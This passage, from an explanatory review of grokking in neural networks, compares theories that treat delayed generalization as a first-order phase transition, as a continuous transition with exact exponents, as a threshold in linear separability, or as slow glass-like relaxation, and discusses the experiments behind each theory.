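exp(−E/2σ²) × (a Gaussian factor from the weight decay),

where E is the summed squared error on the training examples and σ² is the strength of the noise. Bayes' rule gives the same expression if one starts from a Gaussian guess about the weights, called the prior, and assumes that the labels carry noise of variance σ². A fully trained network is then a random draw from a Bayesian posterior, and the methods of equilibrium physics apply to it.

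### One neuron at a time

The posterior couples all the weights. To decouple them, Rubin and colleagues use the adaptive-kernel theory, which Seroussi, Naveh and Ringel published in 2023. A kernel is a table that shows, for each pair of inputs, how similarly the hidden layer responds to the two. In an infinitely wide network with the usual scaling of the weights, training doesn't change the kernel, so the network can only reweight features it already has. Physicists call such a network a Gaussian process. In the adaptive theory, the kernel depends on the task, and one has to solve for it.

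For this to work in a wide network, the output weights must shrink faster than usual as N grows. This is called mean-field scaling. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) explains why for deep Bayesian networks. Without some rescaling, the prior outweighs the data at large N, and the hidden layers stop adapting to the task.

With this scaling, the rest of the network affects a neuron only through the remaining prediction error, much as the other spins in the mean-field magnet affect a spin only through the average magnetization. The neurons become independent draws from a single distribution, exp(−S(w)). The function S, called the action, is the weight-decay penalty on w minus a term proportional to the squared correlation between the neuron's responses and the remaining error. A stronger correlation lowers the action and so makes w more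 probable.

In this theory, the error determines how the neurons are distributed, the neurons determine the kernel Q, and the kernel determines the average output through f = Q(Q + σ²)⁻¹y, which gives the error. The equations are solved when the error they give equals the error put into them, as with the magnetization m in m = tanh(m/T).

For the cubic teacher, the only property of a neuron that matters is its overlap with the teacher, Φ = w·w*, which is the order parameter. If b is the part of the linear component that the network has not yet learned and c is the same for the cubic component, the action is

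S = d·[Φ²/(2σ_w²) − (2u/π)·g·(b − 2cg)²], with g = Φ²/(1 + 2σ_w² + 2Φ²).

Here σ_w² sets the size of the weights under the prior, and u combines the remaining settings of the experiment. The factor d in front makes the input dimension the measure of system size.

Rubin and colleagues set σ_w² = 0.5 and ε = −0.3. Before the transition the network has learned none of the cubic part, so c = −0.3. At the critical value u = 30.2, the self-consistency condition gives b ≈ 0.295. S/d is then 0 at Φ = 0, rises to 0.010 near Φ = 0.4, and returns to 0 near Φ = 0.7 before climbing steeply. The dip near 0.7 is the second valley, which Rubin and colleagues place roughly at 1, and it has a mirror image at negative Φ. The unlearned cubic part creates this valley, because with c = 0 and the other values unchanged, S would rise steadily from its minimum at Φ = 0.

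### Droplets

Below the critical point, every neuron is in the valley at Φ = 0. The overlaps follow a bell curve centered on zero, which gradually widens along the teacher's direction as the amount of data increases. This widening lets the network learn the linear part of the rule, but not the cubic part.

When the second valley becomes as deep as the first, only some of the neurons move into it. The neurons that move reduce the error, and that error is what made the second valley deep. If all the neurons moved at once, the second valley would become shallower and the valley at Φ = 0 would again be the deeper one. At equilibrium, just enough neurons move to keep the two valleys equally deep, and the rest have not learned the cubic rule.

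Rubin and colleagues compare this to compressing a vapour. As the volume shrinks, the pressure rises until the liquid is as favourable as the vapour. Condensing all the vapour would lower the pressure and make the liquid unfavourable again, so only some of it condenses into droplets. The droplets correspond to neurons that have aligned with the teacher's direction, and this mixed phase persists over a range of settings. With still more data, the network enters the third phase, in which the valley at zero is no longer favourable and every neuron specializes.

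Because of this feedback, the share of specialized neurons grows from zero in the mixed phase, so the error of the whole network changes continuously. Someone who plotted only the test error of a very large network against noise or data would see a kink where the mixed phase begins and another where it ends, as in the pressure of a vapour under compression. The transition is still first-order in the sense that two distinct states of a neuron exchange stability.

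### The effective interaction

The quantity u, which Rubin and colleagues call the effective interaction, is

u = n²σ_a²/(σ⁴dN),

where n is the number of training examples and σ_a² sets the size of the output weights. More data raise u, while more noise or a wider network lowers it. Since n and σ² enter only as n/σ², halving the noise has the same effect as doubling the data. For ε = −0.3 the critical value is about 30.2.

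An experimenter can enlarge the network without changing u. Multiplying N and n by 4, d by 2 and σ_a² by 1/2, with σ² fixed, increases the numerator of u by a factor of 16 × 1/2 = 8 and the denominator by 2 × 4 = 8. Doubling d also doubles the factor in front of the action. The theory therefore has the two separate quantities that finite-size scaling needs. Varying u crosses the transition, and increasing d sharpens it.

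### The experiment with the cubic teacher

At the base size, Rubin and colleagues used N = 700, n = 3,000, d = 150 and σ_a² = 8/N. With these values, u reaches 30.2 at a noise of σ² = 0.18. They trained 200 networks, at least four on each of 50 random data sets, for 360,000 passes through the data. This gave them 140,000 neurons for a histogram of overlaps. They repeated this at three other sizes. The last column below is the height of the barrier between the valleys at u = 30.2, calculated from the action above.

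| Scale | N | n | d | Barrier in S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 88 | 375 | 53 | 0.5 |
| 1/2 | 350 | 1,500 | 106 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 700 | 3,000 | 150 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1,400 | 6,000 | 212 | 2.1 |

As the size increased, the cubic part of the output departed from zero more sharply near σ² = 0.18. On the noisy side of the transition, the histograms matched the predicted action, and in larger networks the match extended to rarer overlaps. On the other side, some neurons had overlaps near 1. Close to the transition, the cubic part deviated from the theory, a deviation Rubin and colleagues attribute to finite size. Their formula for the action is exact only up to the transition, and they use a heuristic argument to extend it a short way beyond.

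This is real evidence of sharpening with size, which few claims about grokking have. But the input dimension, which controls the sharpness, varies only by a factor of four. The noise levels listed are 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3, so the data place the change between 0.15 and 0.2, and the more exact figure of 0.18 depends heavily on the theory.

The barriers are also very low. At d = 150, a neuron is at the top of the barrier about a fifth as often as at the bottom of either valley, so the two states are hardly separate. The transition is therefore only weakly first-order, like those of nematic liquid crystals. Raising the barrier to 10 along the same scaling path would require d = 1,000, with about 31,000 neurons and 133,000 examples.

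The experiment also bears on how much data a network needs. A Gaussian process treats all cubic polynomials of its inputs alike, so to find the right one it needs roughly as many examples as there are polynomials, about half a million for d = 150. The trained networks began to learn the cubic part from 3,000 examples. Rubin and colleagues suggest that the neurons learn which direction matters from the easy linear part, then use that direction to learn the cubic part. They conjecture that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to d rather than d³. Their scaling experiment does not test this, because it increases n as d².

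A Gaussian process may also be too weak a baseline. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) argues that comparing finite networks only with the infinite-width limit can mislead, because a much simpler theory, in which training only rescales the kernel, already explains most of the difference between them. That study covers other tasks and networks. Rubin and colleagues suggest that mean-field scaling may separate their results from such rescaling theories, but they leave the question open.

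### Modular addition

The second model learns the standard grokking task. Its network squares each neuron's weighted sum and has one output for each possible answer. Rubin and colleagues solve the equations for p = 401 and report no simulations of their own for this model.

The problem is tractable because the addition table is symmetric. Shifting either number, or multiplying both by the same factor, leaves the table's form unchanged once the answers are relabelled. The average output is therefore always a scaled-down copy of the correct table, and a single number, the unlearned share r, describes the error. It equals σ²/(λ + σ²), where λ measures how much weight the kernel gives the target, and it is 1 when the network has learned nothing. Before the transition, the kernel gives equal weight to 160,000 wave patterns, only 400 of which make up the target, so a network in this state would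 need practically the whole table as training data.

Let x be the squared strength of a neuron's weights at one frequency, taken as equal for the two numbers. The action per unit of p is

x − Gx² + γx³/3, where G = 2σ_a²p²r²/(Nσ⁴).

The first term comes from ordinary weight decay, the second is the reward, and the third is an extra penalty. At small x the first term always dominates, so the ignorant state stays locally stable no matter how strong the reward is, as in the parity machine. As G increases, a second valley appears at large x and eventually becomes as deep as the first.

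In the mixed phase the two valleys are equally deep, which requires G = 2√(γ/3). Since r/σ² is 1/(λ + σ²), this fixes the sum λ + σ². With the paper's settings (N = 1,000, σ_a² = 0.002/N, γ = 0.0001), the sum is 0.236 throughout the mixed phase. If every neuron specialized, λ would be 0.06, so the specialized share is (0.236 − σ²)/0.06. The share is zero when the noise σ² is 0.236, one half at 0.206 and one at 0.176. Each 0.01 reduction in noise converts another sixth of the neurons.

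Rubin and colleagues solve the full equations numerically and find a mixed phase from about 0.227 to 0.175, close to these values. They report that the error falls by 30% across this phase, compared with about 25% in the hand calculation. In grokking, accuracy goes from chance to nearly perfect. Accuracy can improve far more than the error does because it depends only on which output is largest, and in a shrunken copy of the correct table the largest output is already the right one. The specialized weights are cosine waves, the form that Andrey Gromov described in 2023 for networks that grok modular addition.

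Rubin and colleagues made the model solvable by adding an artificial penalty, which appears in the action as the term in x³. Without this term, the action would have no lowest point, because the reward from squared activations outgrows ordinary weight decay. They chose a penalty that acts on each frequency separately, which no standard training method does. They report that a more natural penalty, on the sixth power of each weight, gives qualitatively similar results, although they could analyse it only approximately.

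A second difficulty is that training might never reach the equilibrium. When the two valleys are equally deep, the barrier between them is about 26 per unit of p, or more than 10,000 for p = 401. Since the waiting time grows exponentially with the barrier, a network that started without having learned the task would never learn it. The barrier shrinks as the noise falls, but at a noise of 0.01, far below the transition, it is still in the tens. Real networks do learn modular addition, with different penalties and little noise, and their threshold for doing so may be far from the one calculated here.

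### The missing delay

None of the calculations so far describes grokking in its usual sense. Time is not a control parameter, and the networks are at equilibrium, so there are no earlier and later stages of training to compare. The theory also replaces sums over training examples with averages over all possible inputs. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that this "washes out the generalization phenomena associated with Grokking". In modular addition, the network trains on the entire table, which leaves no unseen sums to fail on. Before the transition, the network has not memorized its training examples, and its error is as large on them as on any other input.

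Rubin and colleagues did not demonstrate hysteresis or show that longer training can drive the transition, although *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) credits them with both.

They argue, in part, that networks often behave similarly as a function of time and of data. This is natural when each training step uses a new example, because training time and the amount of data then grow together. But in grokking experiments the network sees the same examples thousands of times, and the number of examples stays fixed throughout the delay.

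Their stronger reply is another experiment with the cubic teacher, on data sets small enough for training and test error to differ. They trained 50 networks at each of three widths for 7 million passes, with n = 600, d = 150, ε = −1.2 and noise of 0.05. Narrowing the network raises u. As the width fell from 2,800 to 1,400 and then 700, two new valleys appeared in the measured action. At a width of 700, the test loss stayed flat or rose slightly for a long time and then dropped sharply. In the narrower networks, the cubic part of the output kept improving on test inputs after it had levelled off on the training inputs.

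So the networks that cross the predicted transition are also the ones that generalize late, which supports a link between the two but doesn't show that the transition causes the delay. All the runs used the same input dimension and the same amount of data, so they cannot show whether the transition sharpens as the system grows. The variable that drives the change is width, and Bi and colleagues regard changing the width as changing the model class. Rubin and colleagues only conjecture that first-order transitions are a potential mechanism of grokking.

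Escape from a metastable state would supply the missing connection with time. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) develops this idea in a simpler model, where the logarithm of the waiting time is proportional to the batch size divided by the learning rate. This explanation is doubtful for the cubic experiment, where the barriers are tiny. A single neuron can cross a barrier of 1.5 quickly, so the long wait in those networks probably has another cause, unless the barrier is much higher at ε = −1.2.

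Generalization can also be delayed without any barrier crossing. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) finds a threshold in δ, the number of examples per input dimension, for networks trained by gradient descent. In one experiment with 5,000 input dimensions, the network had to recover a hidden direction from data that do not reveal its sign, and the predicted threshold was δ ≈ 6. At δ = 5, the network never found the direction. At δ = 15, it overfitted first and generalized only at a training time of about 100. At δ = 50, it learned quickly, with hardly any gap between training and test error. The delay grows as δ falls towards the threshold.

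The two explanations predict different delays when the number of input dimensions, d, is large. In the gradient-descent theory, the time to overfit does not depend on d, and the network starts to learn the direction after a time proportional to log d, so going from a thousand dimensions to a million only doubles that time. If networks had to cross a barrier proportional to d, the delay would grow exponentially with d.

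### Later work on specialization

Later studies have mostly supported the idea that neurons specialize abruptly as data increase. *Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel, 2025) estimates the amount of data needed for specialization. It starts from the bound that the number of examples must be at least proportional to −log of the probability that a random, untrained network already resembles the target. The problem is then to find the most probable way for a random network to do so.

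A three-layer network can learn a cubic target in several ways, each with a different penalty. If no neuron specializes, the penalty grows as d³. If M of the N neurons in the second layer align with the teacher's direction, each adds about d to the penalty, and having so few neurons carry the signal adds another N/M. The total, Md + N/M, is smallest at M = √(N/d), where it is of order √(Nd). For N = d = 1,000, that is of order a thousand, compared with a billion without specialization.

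Their experiments agree with these estimates. In three-layer networks, the curves for different d coincide when plotted against n/d, and the onset of learning sharpens as d grows. In two-layer networks, the number of examples needed is proportional to d, which supports the earlier conjecture, and the number of specialized neurons scales as √(N/d). Under the standard scaling of weights, a network with a hundred times as many neurons as inputs therefore has only on the order of ten droplets. Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel now describe a "potential specialization-grokking link" and list the dynamics of learning among future extensions.

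*A simple mean field model of feature learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) builds on the 2023 theory but keeps the finite training set instead of averaging over all inputs. Its main task is sparse parity, where the label is the product of a few of the input's ±1 entries. The theory gives a good estimate of how much data is needed for learning to begin. Below that amount, the order parameter, which is the network's alignment with the target, is zero. But real networks improve much faster past this point than the theory predicts.

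Göring and colleagues trace the difference to competition between neurons. A neuron that starts with a better alignment receives larger updates and aligns further. This reduces the error that all neurons share, so the others get a weaker signal and weight decay outweighs it. A few neurons end up strongly aligned while most stay near where they began. The theory matched the measured learning curves when it was allowed to adjust the typical weight size for each input separately.

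The resulting picture looks much like droplets, but the transition begins differently. In the theory of Rubin and colleagues, the ignorant state is still locally stable when another state becomes equally favourable. In the theory of Göring and colleagues, learning begins when the ignorant state becomes unstable. This can happen at the spinodal of a first-order transition, but continuous transitions also begin this way.

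## The case that grokking is a continuous transition with exact exponents

In *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, Žunkovič and Ilievski (2024) argue that grokking is a continuous transition, with no barrier to cross, and calculate its critical exponent exactly in two models.

Žunkovič and Ilievski view a trained network as early layers that turn each input into a list of features, followed by a last layer that separates the classes with a flat boundary. Their two models keep only the last layer and replace the learned features with two fixed clouds of points, one per class, with a gap between them. Rubin and colleagues place this work among theories with one trainable layer, which leave out feature learning. Žunkovič and Ilievski concede that feature learning is a crucial part of grokking.

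Their order parameter is the test error. The control parameter is training time, which they compare to inverse temperature, and the thermodynamic limit is the limit of infinitely many test points.

### A threshold moving along a line

In the first model, each input is a single number x. Positive examples lie to the right of a point g, with a density that falls off as exp(−(x − g)). Negative examples are their mirror image, so there are no points between −g and g. The classifier answers "positive" when x exceeds a threshold b, which is the only number that training adjusts. Training minimizes the squared difference between x − b and the label (+1 or −1) over N examples of each class. The labels cancel out, and gradient descent gives

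db/dt = x̄ − b, and so b(t) = x̄ + (b(0) − x̄)e^(−t),

where x̄ is the mean of all the training inputs. The threshold relaxes exponentially towards this mean.

As long as b is above g, the classifier is wrong about the positive points between g and b. They make up half of the following share of the positive class, because the other half of the test points are negative:

E = ½[1 − e^(−(b − g))] for b > g, and E = 0 once b is inside the gap.

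Suppose b(0) = 1, g = 0.1 and x̄ = 0.05. The test error starts at 30% and falls to 13% at t = 1 and 3.8% at t = 2. The threshold reaches the gap when 0.95e^(−t) = 0.05, at t = ln 19 ≈ 2.94. At that point b is falling at a rate of 0.05 and E is close to (b − g)/2, so the error approaches zero linearly, with a slope of 0.025, and then stays there. The exponent is 1 because the error is proportional to the first power of the remaining time. Changing the starting threshold, gap or training mean changes the slope or the time at which the error reaches zero, but not the exponent.

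The training error vanishes earlier, when b passes the smallest positive training example. If that example is at 0.3, this happens at t ≈ 1.33, when the test error is still 9%. The grokking time, which is the delay between zero training error and zero test error, is then ln 5, or about 1.61. In general it is

ln[(x_min − x̄)/(g − x̄)],

with x_min the smallest positive training example. The delay grows without limit as x̄ approaches g, though only logarithmically. If x̄ is greater than g, the threshold stops before it reaches the gap. With x̄ = 0.15, the test error levels off at 2.4% and never reaches zero.

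Whether the classifier generalizes perfectly thus depends on which training examples are drawn. Žunkovič and Ilievski define the grokking probability as the chance that training can bring the test error to zero, including runs with hardly any delay. For two examples per class and no penalty on the weights, this probability is 1 − (1 + 2g)e^(−4g), or 20% when g = 0.1. With a thousand examples per class, x̄ is typically within about 0.02 of zero, so nearly every sample allows zero test error. More data and a wider gap also shorten the expected delay.

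### A plane leaving a ball

In the second model, the positive examples fill a ball of radius 1 in D dimensions evenly. Its centre is on the first axis at a distance c > 1 from the origin, and the negative examples fill the mirror-image ball. The classifier's boundary is a plane through the origin, perpendicular to the weight vector w, and training rotates this plane. Its distance from the centre of the ball is

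h = c·w₁/|w|,

where w₁ is the weight on the first axis. When h exceeds 1, the plane misses both balls and the error is zero. When h is slightly less than 1, the plane cuts a thin cap of height δ = 1 − h off each ball, and the classifier gets the points in these caps wrong.

The exponent comes from the volume of the cap. At a depth s below the tip, its cross-section is a (D − 1)-dimensional disc of radius about √(2s), so the disc's volume is proportional to s^((D−1)/2). Adding up these slices from 0 to δ gives a total proportional to δ^((D+1)/2). The plane is still rotating at a finite speed when it leaves the ball, so δ is proportional to the remaining time t_c − t, and

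E ∝ (t_c − t)^((D+1)/2).

The exponent is 1 in one dimension (D = 1), as in the first model, 2 in three dimensions, and 5.5 in ten. When the exponent is well above 1, the error curve flattens as it approaches zero, so a plot of it shows no kink.

The formula applies when the density of points is finite at the surface of the ball. If the density diverges as r^(−ξ), where r is the distance from the surface, the exponent becomes (D + 1 − 2ξ)/2.

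### Grokking times and the two penalties

With many training examples, the ball model relaxes at two speeds. The weight w₁ settles at a rate of about c². The weights on the other axes shrink at the much slower rate κ = λ₂ + 1/(D + 2), where λ₂ is the strength of weight decay. If these slower weights start small, the test error falls to zero during the fast stage, after a delay that depends on the starting weights.

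Otherwise the classifier has to wait for the slow stage. In the worst case, the training error vanishes when the length of the sideways part falls below c·w₁, and the test error when it falls below √(c² − 1)·w₁. The delay is therefore

(1/2κ)·ln[c²/(c² − 1)],

whatever the starting weights. The distribution of grokking times has a spread-out part from the fast stage and a single spike from the slow one. For D = 5, c = 2 and weight decay of 0.01, about one run in twenty belongs to the spread-out part and the spike is at 0.94. (The published formula has c⁴ in place of c², apparently through a slip in the algebra, which would put the spike at 0.21.)

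Weight decay is also called an L2 penalty, since it is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. An L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of their absolute values and can set small weights to exactly zero. The difference matters a lot in both models. On the line, the condition for zero test error is

|x̄| < g(1 + λ₂) + λ₁,

where λ₁ is the strength of the L1 penalty. L2 multiplies the gap, while L1 adds to it. For a tiny gap of g = 0.001 and two examples per class, an L2 penalty of 0.1 gives a grokking probability of 0.2%, and an L1 penalty of 0.1 gives 20%.

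In the ball model, L1 and L2 penalties differ most when the balls touch (c = 1), because the plane then has to be exactly perpendicular to the first axis. Random variation in the training sample leaves a small weight on every other axis. L2 shrinks these weights but doesn't remove them, so the grokking probability is zero, whereas L1 can remove them. For D = 10, ten examples per class and an L1 penalty of 0.2, the large-sample formula of Žunkovič and Ilievski gives a grokking probability of at least 98%. They suggest that L1 may also help deep networks generalize, but they did not test this.

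### Where the singularity comes from

The test error in these models has a mathematical singularity when it reaches zero, but b(t) is smooth throughout. The kink appears only because the density of points drops abruptly to zero at the edge of the gap. If the two classes were instead Gaussian clusters centred at −1 and +1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the same motion of b would lower the error from 25% to 0.05% along a smooth curve, with no critical time and no exponent.

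Taking the test set to infinity also differs from taking the thermodynamic limit in a magnet. With a finite test set, the error falls in steps. Adding test points makes the steps smaller until they merge into the curve E(t), but it does not make the curve steeper, because the test points, like non-interacting spins, do not influence one another.

As with supercooled water, the critical time differs from run to run. Starting the threshold at b(0) = 2 instead of 1 moves the critical time from 2.94 to 3.66. Žunkovič and Ilievski therefore shift the runs so that they all reach zero error at the same time, then average them. Without this shift, the differences in critical time would smooth out the average curve.

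The exponents have limited universality, since they don't depend on the starting weights, the size of the gap or the penalties. But they vary with D and ξ, which describe the data near the edge, so a measured exponent mainly reflects the data. The dependence on D is also odd for a phase transition, because adding dimensions raises the exponent and weakens the singularity, whereas a physical transition sharpens as the system grows.

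Žunkovič and Ilievski point out that typical data sets in these models show no long delay. To produce a clear delay in one dimension, they moved the training examples of both classes five units away from the gap and left the test distribution unchanged, which introduces a bias that real training sets do not have.

### Learning a cellular automaton

Žunkovič and Ilievski connect their models to a system that does grow without limit. The task is to learn one step of rule 30, a cellular automaton. Each cell in a row is black or white, and its next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. It becomes black if exactly one of the three is black, or if only the left neighbour is white. The student has to predict the next colours for rows of any length M.

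The student is a tensor network, a model built by multiplying many small arrays of numbers. It has one d × d matrix for black and one for white. For each cell, it multiplies the matrices of all the cells to the left, and does the same for those to the right. It rescales the two products and combines them with the cell's own colour to give 2d² features, which are the input to a linear classifier. If the matrices are fixed, cells from rows of any length become points in one space of fixed dimension. As M goes to infinity, the points form two clouds, and the task becomes the kind of problem the solvable models describe.

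Žunkovič and Ilievski use this map to argue more broadly that grokking results from local rules, such as rule 30, while a perceptron with continuous weights learns gradually because its rule gives every input a tiny influence on the label. In the abstract of their 2022 preprint, they claimed to "show" that grokking is a consequence of locality, but in the 2024 version they claim only to "provide evidence" for it.

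The map only partly resolves the objection about size. The inputs become infinitely long, but the classifier still has 2d² weights. In this limit the data form a continuous cloud, and the singularity arises at its edge, as before. In one experiment, the matrices record exactly the colours of the two neighbours, so there are only eight different feature vectors, however long the row. The average error still drops by a quarter in a single jump, which Žunkovič and Ilievski call a first-order transition. Rows of three cells already contain all eight cases, so the jump is as sharp at M = 3 as at infinite length. Test error can jump like this in a finite system because it counts wrong answers, whereas no finite magnet can.

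With random 2 × 2 matrices, the features mix information about the neighbours and more distant cells, and the average error goes to zero continuously. Žunkovič and Ilievski measured the exponent for three such choices of matrices and also estimated the cloud's dimension D and the divergence ξ at its edge. Substituting these estimates into (D + 1 − 2ξ)/2 gives a predicted exponent.

| Matrices | Effective dimension | Estimated ξ | Exponent from the formula | Measured exponent |
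|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Example 2 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Example 3 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 0.40 | 0.84 |

They consider the agreement reasonable in two of the three cases. But all three estimates of ξ are above 1, and the derivation requires ξ to be below 1 because the total probability near the edge would otherwise be infinite. The models also predicted the effect of L2 incorrectly. In the ball model, moderate L2 raises the grokking probability, but among 20,000 random choices of matrices, it reduced the share for which the task was solvable.

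Žunkovič and Ilievski also trained the whole student, including the matrices, from about 1,000 random starts at each of three sizes, d = 10, 20 and 40. Delayed generalization was typical, and the effective dimension of the features dropped just before the error vanished. The fitted exponent was 2.0 to 2.8 without a penalty, 0.8 to 1.1 with L2 and 0.6 to 0.7 with L1. In the solvable models, by contrast, the penalties don't affect the exponent. The shape of the average curve depended only slightly on d. If d is the right measure of system size, this is evidence against a phase transition.

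### A threshold in the amount of data

In *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2024) study a classifier that is almost as simple, but their control parameter stays fixed during training. The two classes are at −μ and +μ on one axis. Every example also has d coordinates of Gaussian noise that carry no information about its class. They train the classifier by logistic regression on N examples, and the control parameter is λ = d/N.

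Multiplying each negative example by −1 makes "positive" the correct answer for every example. The classifier's output is then b + S·x, where b is its weight on the informative axis, x is the noise and S contains the weights on the noise. For a new example, S·x is Gaussian with standard deviation σ|S|, where σ is the strength of the noise relative to μ. The accuracy is the probability that b + S·x is positive. It depends smoothly on b/(σ|S|) and approaches 100% only as this ratio goes to infinity. The test error has no kink at any point in training.

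The final accuracy depends on whether the noise alone can fit the training data, that is, whether some S makes S·x positive for all N examples. If such an S exists, the classifier keeps relying on noise however long it trains, and its accuracy stays below 100%. If not, S settles at a finite length while b keeps growing, so the accuracy approaches 100%.

Wendel's 1962 theorem gives the probability that such an S exists, which equals the probability of getting fewer than d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. The expected number of heads is about N/2, so the threshold is at λ = ½, or two examples per weight. The same limit applies when a perceptron with continuous weights memorizes random labels. In this model, the change sharpens with size. At λ = 0.45 the probability is 16% for a hundred examples, 0.08% for a thousand and about 10^(−23) for ten thousand. For large N, the curves for different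 sizes coincide when plotted against (λ − ½)√N, as finite-size scaling requires.

The delay occurs just below the threshold. With strong noise, S quickly reaches its final length, while b grows only as the logarithm of the training time. As λ approaches ½ from below, the final length of S diverges, and b needs longer and longer to outweigh it. To calculate the delay, Beck and colleagues replace the training set with two points on a line, which stand for the two extremes of the data. In this reduced model the length of S tends to

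ln[1/(1 − 2λ)]/(2(1 − λ)).

The test loss then takes about exp[½ ln²(1 − 2λ)] times as long as the training loss to reach the same low level, apart from a constant factor. This expression is about 14 at λ = 0.45, 40,000 at 0.495 and 20 billion at 0.4995, and it diverges as λ approaches 1/2. Physicists call such a divergence critical slowing down. In an earlier linear-regression model by the same researchers, the threshold is at λ = 1 and the delay diverges only logarithmically.

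Beck and colleagues confirmed the pattern in simulations with 40,000 examples and σ = 5, where the delay was significant only when λ was close to ½. With ordinary gradient descent, test accuracy rose from the start, without the initial plateau at chance seen in the best-known examples of grokking. Using Adam at λ = 0.495 did produce such a plateau. When they gave the classes some spread along the informative axis, generalization still came late but was no longer perfect.

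The transition is continuous, but its test error has no critical exponent. Above the threshold, the final error is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds 1/(σM), where the margin M is the largest distance that a plane through the origin can keep from all the training points. Halving σM from 0.5 to 0.25 reduces the error from 2.3% to 0.003%. Since M shrinks roughly in proportion to λ − ½, the error vanishes faster than any power of λ − ½.

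The mechanism also differs from that of a first-order transition. The training loss is convex, so it has no second valley and no metastable state. At a fixed λ below ½, the delay should approach a constant as N grows instead of increasing exponentially.

Beck and colleagues conjecture that grokking in general happens near critical points, and that the training fraction in modular arithmetic is analogous to λ. This would fit the steep increase in delay that Power and colleagues found as they removed training data. But an addition table is finite, and the networks that learn it also have to learn their features. Beck and colleagues leave these cases to future work and do not claim that separability produces the critical point there.

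## The case that grokking is slow relaxation, not a change of phase

Beck and colleagues' threshold concerns the final state of training, whereas grokking is a change at one moment in a single run. Some physicists think this moment has little to do with phases and compare it to the slow settling of a system out of equilibrium.

Small, clean droplets of supercooled water can stay liquid down to nearly −40 °C. A plot of density against time has a sharp step when the droplet freezes, but it crossed the transition earlier, when it cooled past 0 °C with no visible change.

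Many liquids never crystallize if they cool fast enough. Their molecules become too slow to rearrange, and the liquid turns into a glass, which is as disordered as a liquid but rigid. The glass then slowly moves towards a more stable arrangement, a process called relaxation that can take far longer than the cooling did.

### Time as a control parameter

Žunkovič and Ilievski use training time as a control parameter. The main objection is that nobody can hold a network at step 1,000 and wait for it to stop changing, as an experimenter can with a magnet at a chosen temperature.

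The dynamics can still have a genuine transition, but only in a limit, because the loss of a finite network changes smoothly under gradient flow. One option is to let the training time go to infinity and plot the final state against a quantity that stays fixed during training. If this curve becomes singular as the system grows, the long-time behaviour has a transition, as in Beck and colleagues' classifier.

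The other option is to rescale time. If the delay t* grows with system size, one can plot accuracy against t/t* and see whether the curves for larger systems approach a step at t/t* = 1. This test is much easier to pass, because the rise in accuracy only has to widen more slowly than the delay grows. The curves can pass even if they don't steepen at all in ordinary time.

### Grokking as the relaxation of a glass

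*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) treats a network's weights as the particles of a physical system and its training loss as the energy. In this analogy, memorization is fast cooling, because the optimizer lowers the loss before the weights can become organized. The resulting state is a glass, and late generalization is its relaxation.

They tested this by measuring entropy, defined as the logarithm of the volume of weight space that has a given training loss and test accuracy. Random sampling would almost never find a state with low loss, so they used Wang–Landau sampling. The sampler keeps an estimate of the entropy for each cell on a grid of loss and accuracy. Each visit to a cell raises its estimate, and a force pushes the weights towards cells with lower estimates. Eventually the sampler visits all cells equally often, and the estimate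 equals the entropy up to a constant. For modular addition this took 60 million updates, or about 6,000 GPU-hours.

The network was a one-layer transformer trained on half of the table for p = 67. In ordinary training on x + y and x² + y, the path through the grid is L-shaped, because the loss first falls while test accuracy stays low, and then accuracy rises while the loss stays low. Zhang and colleagues found no dip in entropy along the second leg, and the loss has no barrier there either. At low loss, entropy also peaks at an accuracy far above the memorizing network's. They conclude that the memorizing network is neither at equilibrium nor in a metastable state, and that grokking is not a first-order transition.

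They also suppressed grokking by fixing the norm of the weights (their overall length) at 30. Training then stayed close to the equilibrium curve, as a liquid does when it cools slowly.

Finally, they turned the sampler into an optimizer called WanD, which estimates entropy as a function of training loss alone. On modular addition it generalized after about 2,000 steps, roughly as fast as AdamW (Adam with weight decay), but with almost no gap between training and test accuracy. The weight norm rose to about 175, so generalization does not require small weights. WanD is sensitive to its settings and becomes unstable near generalization. In a further comparison across training fractions, they used test accuracy to set the mix of WanD and AdamW in each update, so the test set influenced training in those runs.

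The entropy measurements are strong evidence that generalizing states are plentiful at half the table, but weaker evidence against a first-order transition. Zhang and colleagues argue that such a transition would make equilibrium accuracy jump, whereas they find a continuous curve. But they plot accuracy against energy, and a first-order transition can look continuous when plotted that way. While ice melts, for example, the average density of the ice and water changes gradually as heat is added, even though density jumps as a function of temperature. Any finite system also smooths out a jump, and they measured only one value of p.

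A plot of loss against accuracy can also fail to show a barrier if the states on both sides have similar loss and accuracy. Still, in Rubin and colleagues' model of modular addition, the barrier for one neuron would be about 1,700 at p = 67 when the two valleys are equally deep. A barrier that large should be easy to detect, unless the transformer trained on half the addition table is already past the spinodal, the point where the barrier disappears.

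### Swapping weights to speed up relaxation

Several of the same researchers later measured how far the weights move during training. In *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of transformer on 70% of the table for x² + y mod 67, in 20 runs of 10,000 epochs each. The distance the weights moved in 20 epochs fell from about 1 to 0.01 within the first hundred epochs, and to about 0.0001 by the end.

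They also copied a network at different points in training, added tiny noise to the copies and continued training them separately. Copies made at the start drifted apart, stopped diverging during memorization and diverged again around the time of generalization. Copies made after 100 or 1,000 epochs stayed nearly identical for much longer. This dependence on a system's history, which physicists call ageing, is typical of glasses.

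The third measurement was the fractal dimension of the network's path through weight space, which compares the path's length with the distance covered. A dimension of 1 means a straight path, and 2 means a random walk. The dimension dropped to about 1 once the network had memorized its data.

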